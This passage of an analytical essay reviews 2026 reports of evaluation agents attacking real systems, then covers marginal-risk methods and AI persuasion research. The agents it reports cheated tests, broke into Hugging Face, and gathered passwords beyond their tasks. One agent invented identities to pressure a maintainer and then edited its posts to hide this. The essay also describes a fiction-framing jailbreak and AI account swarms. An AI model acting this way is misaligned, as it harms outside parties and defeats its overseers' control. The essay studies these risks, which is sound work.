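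Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents three days later, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The company said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

The agents did all this for a test score. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Most had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating, but some had read online that the marking software also checked how an agent had found its answer. They carried on for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

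The agents did not all behave alike. Some left the group, and one of these called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its notes. Another paused because its instructions did not cover attacks on outside systems, then resumed after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Others drifted away from their own tasks altogether and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. No person had given them that goal, which makes this the hardest part of the episode to reconcile with the idea that people set an AI system's goals.

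Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude had been told that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open, so Claude reached those systems without breaking out of the test environment.

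The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, eventually identified the target as real in all four of its runs and carried on each time. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had correctly written in its notes that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then concluded that the setting must be simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

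AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

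The AISI agent lied to strangers to complete AISI's task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. It differs from scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another. A scheming agent would have misled AISI about what it was trying to do. Fortune quotes the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as seeing no sign of scheming in the OpenAI case either.

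These reports are a poor guide to how often agents behave this way. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, by searching a large collection of past tests. AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12, in one difficult exercise with open internet access, and a single agent's sustained campaign produced most of the 19 actions AISI reported. AISI also could not tell how far the agents had treated the real world as part of a fictional exercise. Similar behaviour continued after the summer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data.

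### Engineering faults and learned behaviour

One response to these incidents is that they were fixable engineering faults, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. All three organisations had switched off protections that ordinary customers' systems have, to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access without ruling out attacks on real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no legitimate solution.

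OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that these protections, which had been missing before, could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of the models' working notes would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Better training may help as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, of whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

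The counter-argument is that nobody programmed these faults. An engineer can trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code and fix them, but no line of Claude's or GPT's code contains an instruction to invent a false identity. OpenAI thinks its agents sent unauthorised messages because it had trained them to work together in exercises where this was allowed, and they did the same in a setting where it wanted them to work alone.

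In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later understood it as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further, arguing that training agents to succeed at coding, hacking and games gives them goals at several levels: to complete the task at hand, to repeat whatever worked before and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. The agents that collected passwords for the group fit the goal of gaining abilities well. The argument explains the refusals less well, since other agents in the same test declined to join in despite similar training.

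A learned fault can still have an engineering remedy. Developers can change the rewards, retrain the model and restrict its access, and the result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that this can work. But a score of zero on a test modelled on a known incident is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought to test, and OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may look different. Unlike ordinary bugs, capable agents also search for another route when one is closed, as they did within days of OpenAI's repairs in July. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, doubts that OpenAI can meet the challenges ahead while it treats all this as a practical engineering problem, however much its engineering improves.

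### Which senses of "tool" still fit

The claim that people can stop an AI system has held up best of the four things they may mean by calling it a tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all halted their tests once they understood what was happening, and AISI did so within about an hour of discovering the problem. The difficulty was noticing the problem, as OpenAI's agents were back online for 11 days before an alert led staff to them, and by then the agents had broken into another company.

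People still set the tasks, but they no longer reliably set the smaller goals an agent adopts along the way, especially when the task is very hard or impossible. It is less clear whether present systems have aims of their own. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to finish what someone had asked them to do, and there is no good evidence of a hidden purpose. But the agents that gathered access for the group had abandoned their assigned tasks, which could be described either as an aim or as a habit left over from training.

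The programming data fit the comparison between AI and electricity, since a large gain in one part of the work has so far produced a much smaller gain in finished products. The attacks resemble earlier technology less closely. Computer worms have long spread beyond their makers' control, but they do not invent colleagues to persuade a stranger that their code is safe, as AI did in these attacks.

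Premise 1 therefore remains a fair description of chatbots and of most supervised work with agents. It is least accurate for highly capable agents that run for days on very hard tasks with few safeguards.

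## Marginal risk: measuring the harm that AI adds

Premise 2 covers only the harm that AI adds, since some frauds committed with a chatbot would have happened without one. An AI system's marginal risk is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm from the means available without it.

Marginal risk became more widely used in AI policy during a debate over open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that studies of these models' risks disagreed partly because they examined different parts of the problem. One researcher might warn that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, while another points out that the same information is on the internet.

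### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who studies whether open models make some kind of misuse worse should do six things:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk, given those defences.
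5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons against this list, and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right, but it does not alone show that open models make these dangers worse.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and by 2020 users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000. But open models let people with no skill produce images of a specific person, and some victims were already known. Defending against this looked hard because the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

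The second case was the automated search for weaknesses in software. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the weaknesses first. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model, and they judged the marginal risk low. Under the sixth step, they noted that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

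That assumption now looks doubtful. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) found that AI models had become very effective at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and that the situation favoured attackers and might do so for some time. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement may have been correct at the time, but it needs redoing.

### A formula and an invented example

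The harm to expect from a type of attack in a year is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The marginal harm is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. In this invented example, criminals run fraud campaigns against companies, and each successful campaign costs the victim $5 million.

| Situation | Campaigns a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
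|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2% | $1 million |
| With AI | 20 | 3% | $3 million |
| With AI and a better email filter | 20 | 1% | $1 million |

Before the new filter, AI's marginal harm is $2 million a year. Doubling the campaigns alone would have added $1 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $0.5 million. The other $0.5 million arises because the extra campaigns also succeed more often.

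The filter brings the total back to $1 million, but AI still adds harm. If the filter is equally good at stopping campaigns written without AI, it would cut their success rate from 2% to about 0.67%, and the harm without AI would be about $0.33 million. AI would then be adding about $0.67 million. The public is no worse off than before AI arrived, but it is worse off than it would be with the filter and no AI. People who argue about whether "AI has made fraud worse" may have either comparison in mind.

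The absolute increase in harm matters more than the percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on how companies should set safety limits, gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Precise figures are rarely available for real attacks, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk AI adds to nine kinds of cyberattack. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, then estimates how each factor would change from a baseline of little or no AI use if attackers had the best AI of late 2025. Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

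Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, which fits how they were produced. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the others, a language model simulated several experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimated decreases in risk in two scenarios are also suspect. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the average. Trials that compare people with and without AI help can replace some of this guesswork.

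### Cheaper attacks and new ones

AI can add to harm by making an old attack cheaper or by making a new one possible. Kapoor and Narayanan drew this distinction in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. One of their examples of a cheaper attack was an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well, and anyone hoping to crash the market could have paid an artist for ten minutes' work. The hoax spread because a verified account shared it and several other verified accounts repeated it. They argued that distribution is the bottleneck for false content generally.

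Voice cloning was closer to a new capability. Earlier tools were worse and harder to obtain, and they could not imitate someone during a live call. By 2023, a minute of recorded speech was enough to clone a voice. In one case, an elderly couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they thought their son urgently needed money for legal fees. A scam like this can do serious harm with only one victim, so the difficulty of reaching a large audience does not protect against it.

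The distinction helps determine where to look for evidence. If AI only makes an attack cheaper, attempts may increase while the success rate stays the same, and existing defences may still work. A new capability may get past defences that don't account for it, such as a bank clerk recognising a customer's voice.

But even when AI only makes an attack cheaper, a large enough fall in cost can have the same effect as a new capability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a personal letter to each victim costs a fraudster $200 in research and writing and brings in $50 on average, so nobody sends one. If a model cuts the cost to $1, the fraud becomes profitable, and people who were never worth deceiving individually become targets. A reader commenting on *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their essay, objected similarly that messages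 tailored to each recipient are a step change from messages tailored to a group. The reader's claim that cruder targeting had helped decide the 2016 American election is much shakier, but the point about cost does not depend on it.

### Why the main defences against phishing lie elsewhere

Phishing messages appear to come from a trusted source and trick people into giving up passwords or money. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example to argue that AI developers cannot be the main defence against misuse. An attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out employees who have revealed a lot, has a model write to each of them and then uses the passwords they give away. Each request to the model could come from an honest user, and only the attacker's own program contains the plan that connects the requests.

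A developer could train the model to refuse all persuasive emails, but marketing departments would lose a useful product. Or the developer could give the model enough information about its users to judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would give the model more access than its task requires and create a store of personal data that thieves could steal.

Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion because he considers safeguards weak. He describes how researchers obtained a phishing email by telling a model that it was writing a novel about a very convincing employee. Developers can block such tricks once they know about them, but anyone can download open-weight models after other users have removed the trained refusals. Rescorla finds safeguards modestly effective on models that a company hosts itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safeguards deter casual offenders.

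The argument from context has limits. A company that hosts a model can see thousands of requests from one account, which together may reveal a plan that no single request would, though Kapoor and colleagues doubted that the company could reliably tell criminals from security researchers this way. Some outputs, such as a sexual image of a named classmate, are also harmful in themselves, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing much about the user's plans. For such requests, the case for downstream defence depends on the availability of open models, and it does not excuse a company whose own product complies.

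Downstream defences protect the target of an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by when they take effect, and its categories match the terms of the formula. Making it harder to find employees' names and addresses reduces attempts. Staff training, warnings on suspicious emails and a rule that a second person must approve access to sensitive files reduce the chance of success. A company can reduce the harm after a break-in by keeping misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which secrets are real.

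Murray and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances at each necessary step. The same method helps to explain phishing. Suppose criminals send 1,000 emails. Filters let 5% through, 10% of the recipients click, and browser and operating system protections stop 80% of the remaining attacks, so one attack succeeds. If AI makes the messages twice as persuasive and 20% of recipients click, two succeed. Halving the share of emails that get past the filters would bring the number back to one, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

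This arithmetic partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 claim that AI would not make phishing radically more effective. They pointed out that filters check the sender and any link or attachment as well as the wording, so better prose barely helps an email get through. Strong filters keep the number of added victims small, but that number can still double, which matters if criminals can also send many more emails.

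In the 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that downstream defence might leave fact-checkers, journalists and social media platforms paying to counter harms that AI companies had made possible. They suggested that governments look for ways to make the companies pay, including higher taxes. Marginal risk can help to estimate these costs, but deciding who should pay them requires some other principle.

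### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5% over the model before it, and each developer considers 5% acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times its original level, although no developer approved a 165% increase.

The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that the concept lets a developer make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps, and that ten developers taking small steps together increase risk ten times as fast. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, is more measured but finds the same danger in comparing a new model with the riskiest ones already available. It proposes that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

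*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could verify how dangerous or well protected a rival's model was. They also noted that criminals might not know about the riskier model, or might do more damage by using both.

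A comment under *Marginal risk is BS* illustrates the problem with a deliberately simple case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever succeeds first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With only two developers, it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk from the other two. Those three contributions add up to less than nine points, which leaves about 80 points of the risk attributed to no one.

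Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the right comparison depends on the decision. It is reasonable to ask what one more model would change when deciding whether to release it. Judging whether AI has made the world more dangerous requires a fixed baseline without AI. Premise 2 concerns this second question, so the objection does not refute it. But the objection does rule out the common argument that the harm from AI is small because the latest model is only slightly more harmful than last year's. Williams and colleagues still think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, partly because the total risk of a catastrophe is so hard to estimate.

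### Rare disasters

A frequent small loss and a rare enormous one have the same expected harm if their averages are equal. Ten thefts a year of $1 million each cost $10 million a year. An attack that would cost $100 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year also costs $10 million a year on average. A country can insure against the thefts, but the attack might cut off its electricity for weeks.

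One reply is to report the whole range of possible outcomes. Murray and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing a random value for each factor from the experts' estimates and calculating the resulting loss. As AI became more capable, the results varied more and extreme losses became more likely in almost every scenario. In the ransomware case, the results based on human experts' estimates included a few very large losses, which pulled the average above the middle half of those results. An average can therefore reflect rare disasters if the calculation includes them.

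An average of past losses leaves out disasters that have not happened, however likely they were. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their six steps cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Some dangers, unlike fraud, did not exist before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the study by Murray and colleagues, notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the usual sense. Setting the baseline at zero would make the marginal risk equal to the total risk, so the measure would not make the risk easier to estimate.

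### Defences that arrive late

The fifth step gives credit for defences that people could build but may not build in time. In the invented fraud example, a filter that arrives after three years brings annual losses back to $1 million, but by then AI has cost companies an extra $6 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for optimism about some defences. Phishing filters have improved for decades against human attackers, and AI can help defenders too. For example, Google has used language models to extend its automated testing of open-source software, which finds weaknesses before criminals do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that motivated attackers could train their own models anyway, so making AI useless for finding weaknesses would mainly hurt defenders.

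Defenders will not necessarily keep up. Bernardi and colleagues want planning for AI similar to that for cars. Pedestrian deaths in Britain eventually fell, partly because people introduced speed limits and road safety campaigns. Rescorla judges that attackers currently have the advantage in cybersecurity, which suggests that AI-assisted defence has not yet caught up there, even though defenders can use many of the same models.

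The objection is therefore weakest for ordinary phishing, where good defences were in place before chatbots existed. It is much stronger for software vulnerabilities, because a small hospital may take months to install a patch that an attacker can study the day it is released. It also applies to sexual deepfakes, which may harm the person shown even if a platform removes them within hours.

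## Whether AI makes misinformation more persuasive or more widespread

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) is the best-known case for premise 3 on misinformation. Writing in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Simon and colleagues argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were "overblown". People feared that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader, but Simon and colleagues expected modest effects at best. They said little about chatbots' unintentional errors because they saw no clear way for these to spread and become a serious risk to society.

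### More, better and personalised misinformation

The fear about quantity is that anyone can now generate false articles at almost no cost and drown out the true ones. Simon and colleagues replied that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them, and a small group of very active users did most of the reading. These users could easily find accurate news, but many distrusted institutions or were strong partisans, and they preferred the false version. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which would be odd if supply were the limit.

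Distribution is another limit on the effect of AI-generated misinformation. People can read only so much, so a thousand extra false articles mostly compete with existing articles for attention. Kapoor and Narayanan also saw distribution as the bottleneck. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they concluded that watermarks and AI detectors were aimed at the wrong problem and that strengthening defences such as fact-checking would do more good.

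The argument about demand is weaker if demand can change. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, so a flood of posts repeating a claim might create some of the demand for it. The evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive news media, as Simon and colleagues acknowledged, and they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since discussed the risks for Africa.

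Some fear that AI will improve the quality of misinformation, making it look more professional and harder to debunk. Simon and colleagues pointed out that Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible. Producers of misinformation may not want more polish, because a rough video can seem more authentic. Fact-checkers were struggling more with genuine pictures that people had cropped or taken out of context than with deepfakes.

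AI can also improve accurate news. Suppose 98 of every 100 news items a person sees are reliable and two are misleading. If AI makes the reliable items 1% more convincing, it would have to make the misleading ones 49% more convincing to offset that gain. Simon and colleagues put the necessary ratio between 20 and 100 to one.

This calculation assumes that a convincing true story about one subject makes up for a convincing false story about another. A voter who believes a fake notice that the polling station has moved may miss the chance to vote, even if the rest of their news is accurate. Simon and colleagues were also thinking mainly of articles and images, which cannot answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

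Better fakes may also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues replied that this does not depend on AI. By 2017, Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape. They thought that the success of such a denial depends more on partisanship and existing trust in the politician.

Some people fear that AI will write personalised messages that exploit each reader's beliefs. Simon and colleagues answered that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver targeted advertisements, and that targeted political messages have limited effects on most people. They added that language models had no direct information about their users, but this is now out of date because many chatbots draw on earlier conversations with the same person. Simon and colleagues also set aside the possibility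 that chatbots posing as people might befriend someone online and then feed them misinformation, which they considered entirely speculative.

Early experiments mostly found no clear benefit from personalising political messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but that tailoring them to the reader made no detectable difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages. The main contrary evidence came from *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that advertisements matched to a reader's personality worked better, and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could run without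 human input.

### Conversations that change minds

Studies such as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* showed that AI-written text can shift opinions. Larger studies then tested the effect of conversations with AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for an assigned position, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

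The average shift was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Simon and colleagues had said it was unproven that AI would make content more persuasive, and this study largely settles that question for conversations.

Its findings on personalisation, however, match theirs. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Factual claims mattered much more. Telling a model to argue with information made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

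Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade best, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a persuasive model without using a large company's product or bypassing its safeguards.

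Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

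False claims do not seem to be inherently more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, a co-author, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Chatbots seem to persuade people by making many claims, and the settings that produced the most claims also produced more errors. A campaigner could therefore spread misinformation without meaning to, by asking for the most persuasive chatbot available.

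Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conversations between people and AI models before real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, reports that the conversations moved people two or three points towards the model's candidate on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

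Effects were larger in some other contests. They reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people may have had firm views. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot that supported Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot supported his rival, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots. The pro-Carney chatbot alone raised his support by five points compared with people's answers before the conversation. Here too, telling a chatbot to avoid facts weakened it, cutting the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect from 7.2 points to 2.5. All these figures are based on what people said they would do, and they may not vote that way.

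Accuracy was again a problem. Lin and colleagues had told the models to stick to facts, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

Under premise 2, the relevant comparison is with persuasion by people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

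Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI's advantage over human persuasion therefore shrank from 5.6 points per conversation to 1.5.

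That comparison leaves out cost. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so without a chatbot, many campaigns might hold no conversations at all. The harm or benefit to count would then be the AI's whole effect.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In these experiments, researchers recruited people to discuss politics with a model set up to persuade them. Outside an experiment, people have to choose to start such a conversation and stay in it. The effect on a population therefore depends on how many people take part and how much their views shift. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by ten points, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been 0.17 points.

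Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They built a service similar to ChatGPT and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

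The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation by 21 points.

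One reason is that basic income seldom came up, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention.

Low exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who received the arguments because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. Velez and colleagues also compared users whose habits gave the chatbot many chances to persuade them with users whose habits gave it few. The first group had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views shifted no more. A remark about basic income in the middle of a chat about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing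 to keep using it.

The experiment is strong evidence for the sceptics because the chatbot already had a regular audience, which most propagandists lack. It also makes the earlier experiments hard to dismiss as artificial, since people from the same group changed their views substantially once they had the full conversation. A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, for example by training its model to persuade or feeding it biased sources. But the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. They also warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election, and that openings may become more common as more people ask chatbots about politics.

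Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, now accepts that AI can persuade people but still considers getting their attention the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of getting people to read it.

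### Coordinated AI accounts

AI might reduce that cost too, by taking over distribution. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. These accounts have lasting identities and memories. They pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and can work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts tended to post the same text on a fixed schedule, which made them easier to detect.

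Suppose someone uses AI-run accounts to make the people of a town distrust their election office. The accounts join local groups and spend months chatting about football and roadworks. Then a few of them raise doubts about the office, each in different words, and others like the posts and reply. This activity leads the platform's ranking software to show the posts to more people. To residents, several neighbours seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, and some residents repeat it. The operator's software tracks which wording gets the most response and uses it in the next town.

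The appearance of independence matters because agreement among independent people is good evidence. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and decide separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one person controls 101 accounts that all give the same answer, that answer is no more reliable than the person's own.

A swarm could therefore create apparent demand for a claim and spread it through groups that people already trust, which would undermine much of the 2023 argument. It would still have to compete for attention, and platforms could check identities to make accounts harder to open. The weak effect of passing remarks in the experiment by Velez and colleagues also suggests that a swarm might have less influence, but this evidence is limited because they tested a single chatbot, not an apparent crowd.

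Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which relied on human workers. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back. But the figures fit the argument about demand equally well, since the material may mostly have reached people who already agreed with it.

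There is little evidence so far that such swarms are in use. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns, fabricated news outlets, and the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit these sites. They appear to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect web text to train language models, so that chatbots will later repeat the claims. This tactic doesn't need human readers until chatbots repeat the claims, but it doesn't require a swarm.

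In a covert experiment, researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Some accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. The experiment shows that AI accounts can pass as people and persuade them, but it did not test whether AI helps misinformation reach more people, because everyone had come to the forum for an argument.

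Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured their effect. The AISI agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer used a similar tactic on a tiny scale, and it failed.

A successful swarm would be hard to recognise, so the shortage of known cases is only weak reassurance. Better evidence would have to come from the platforms' own data. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for activity too coordinated to be chance, and that outsiders audit the results.

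Swarms might also do harm when people discover them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because users who know that fake accounts are common may start to doubt real people. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon, one of the sceptics, considers the loss of trust in institutions a greater danger than AI persuasion. Simon and colleagues warned in 2023 that exaggerated alarm about AI could itself make people trust accurate news less.

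### Chatbots that weaken false beliefs

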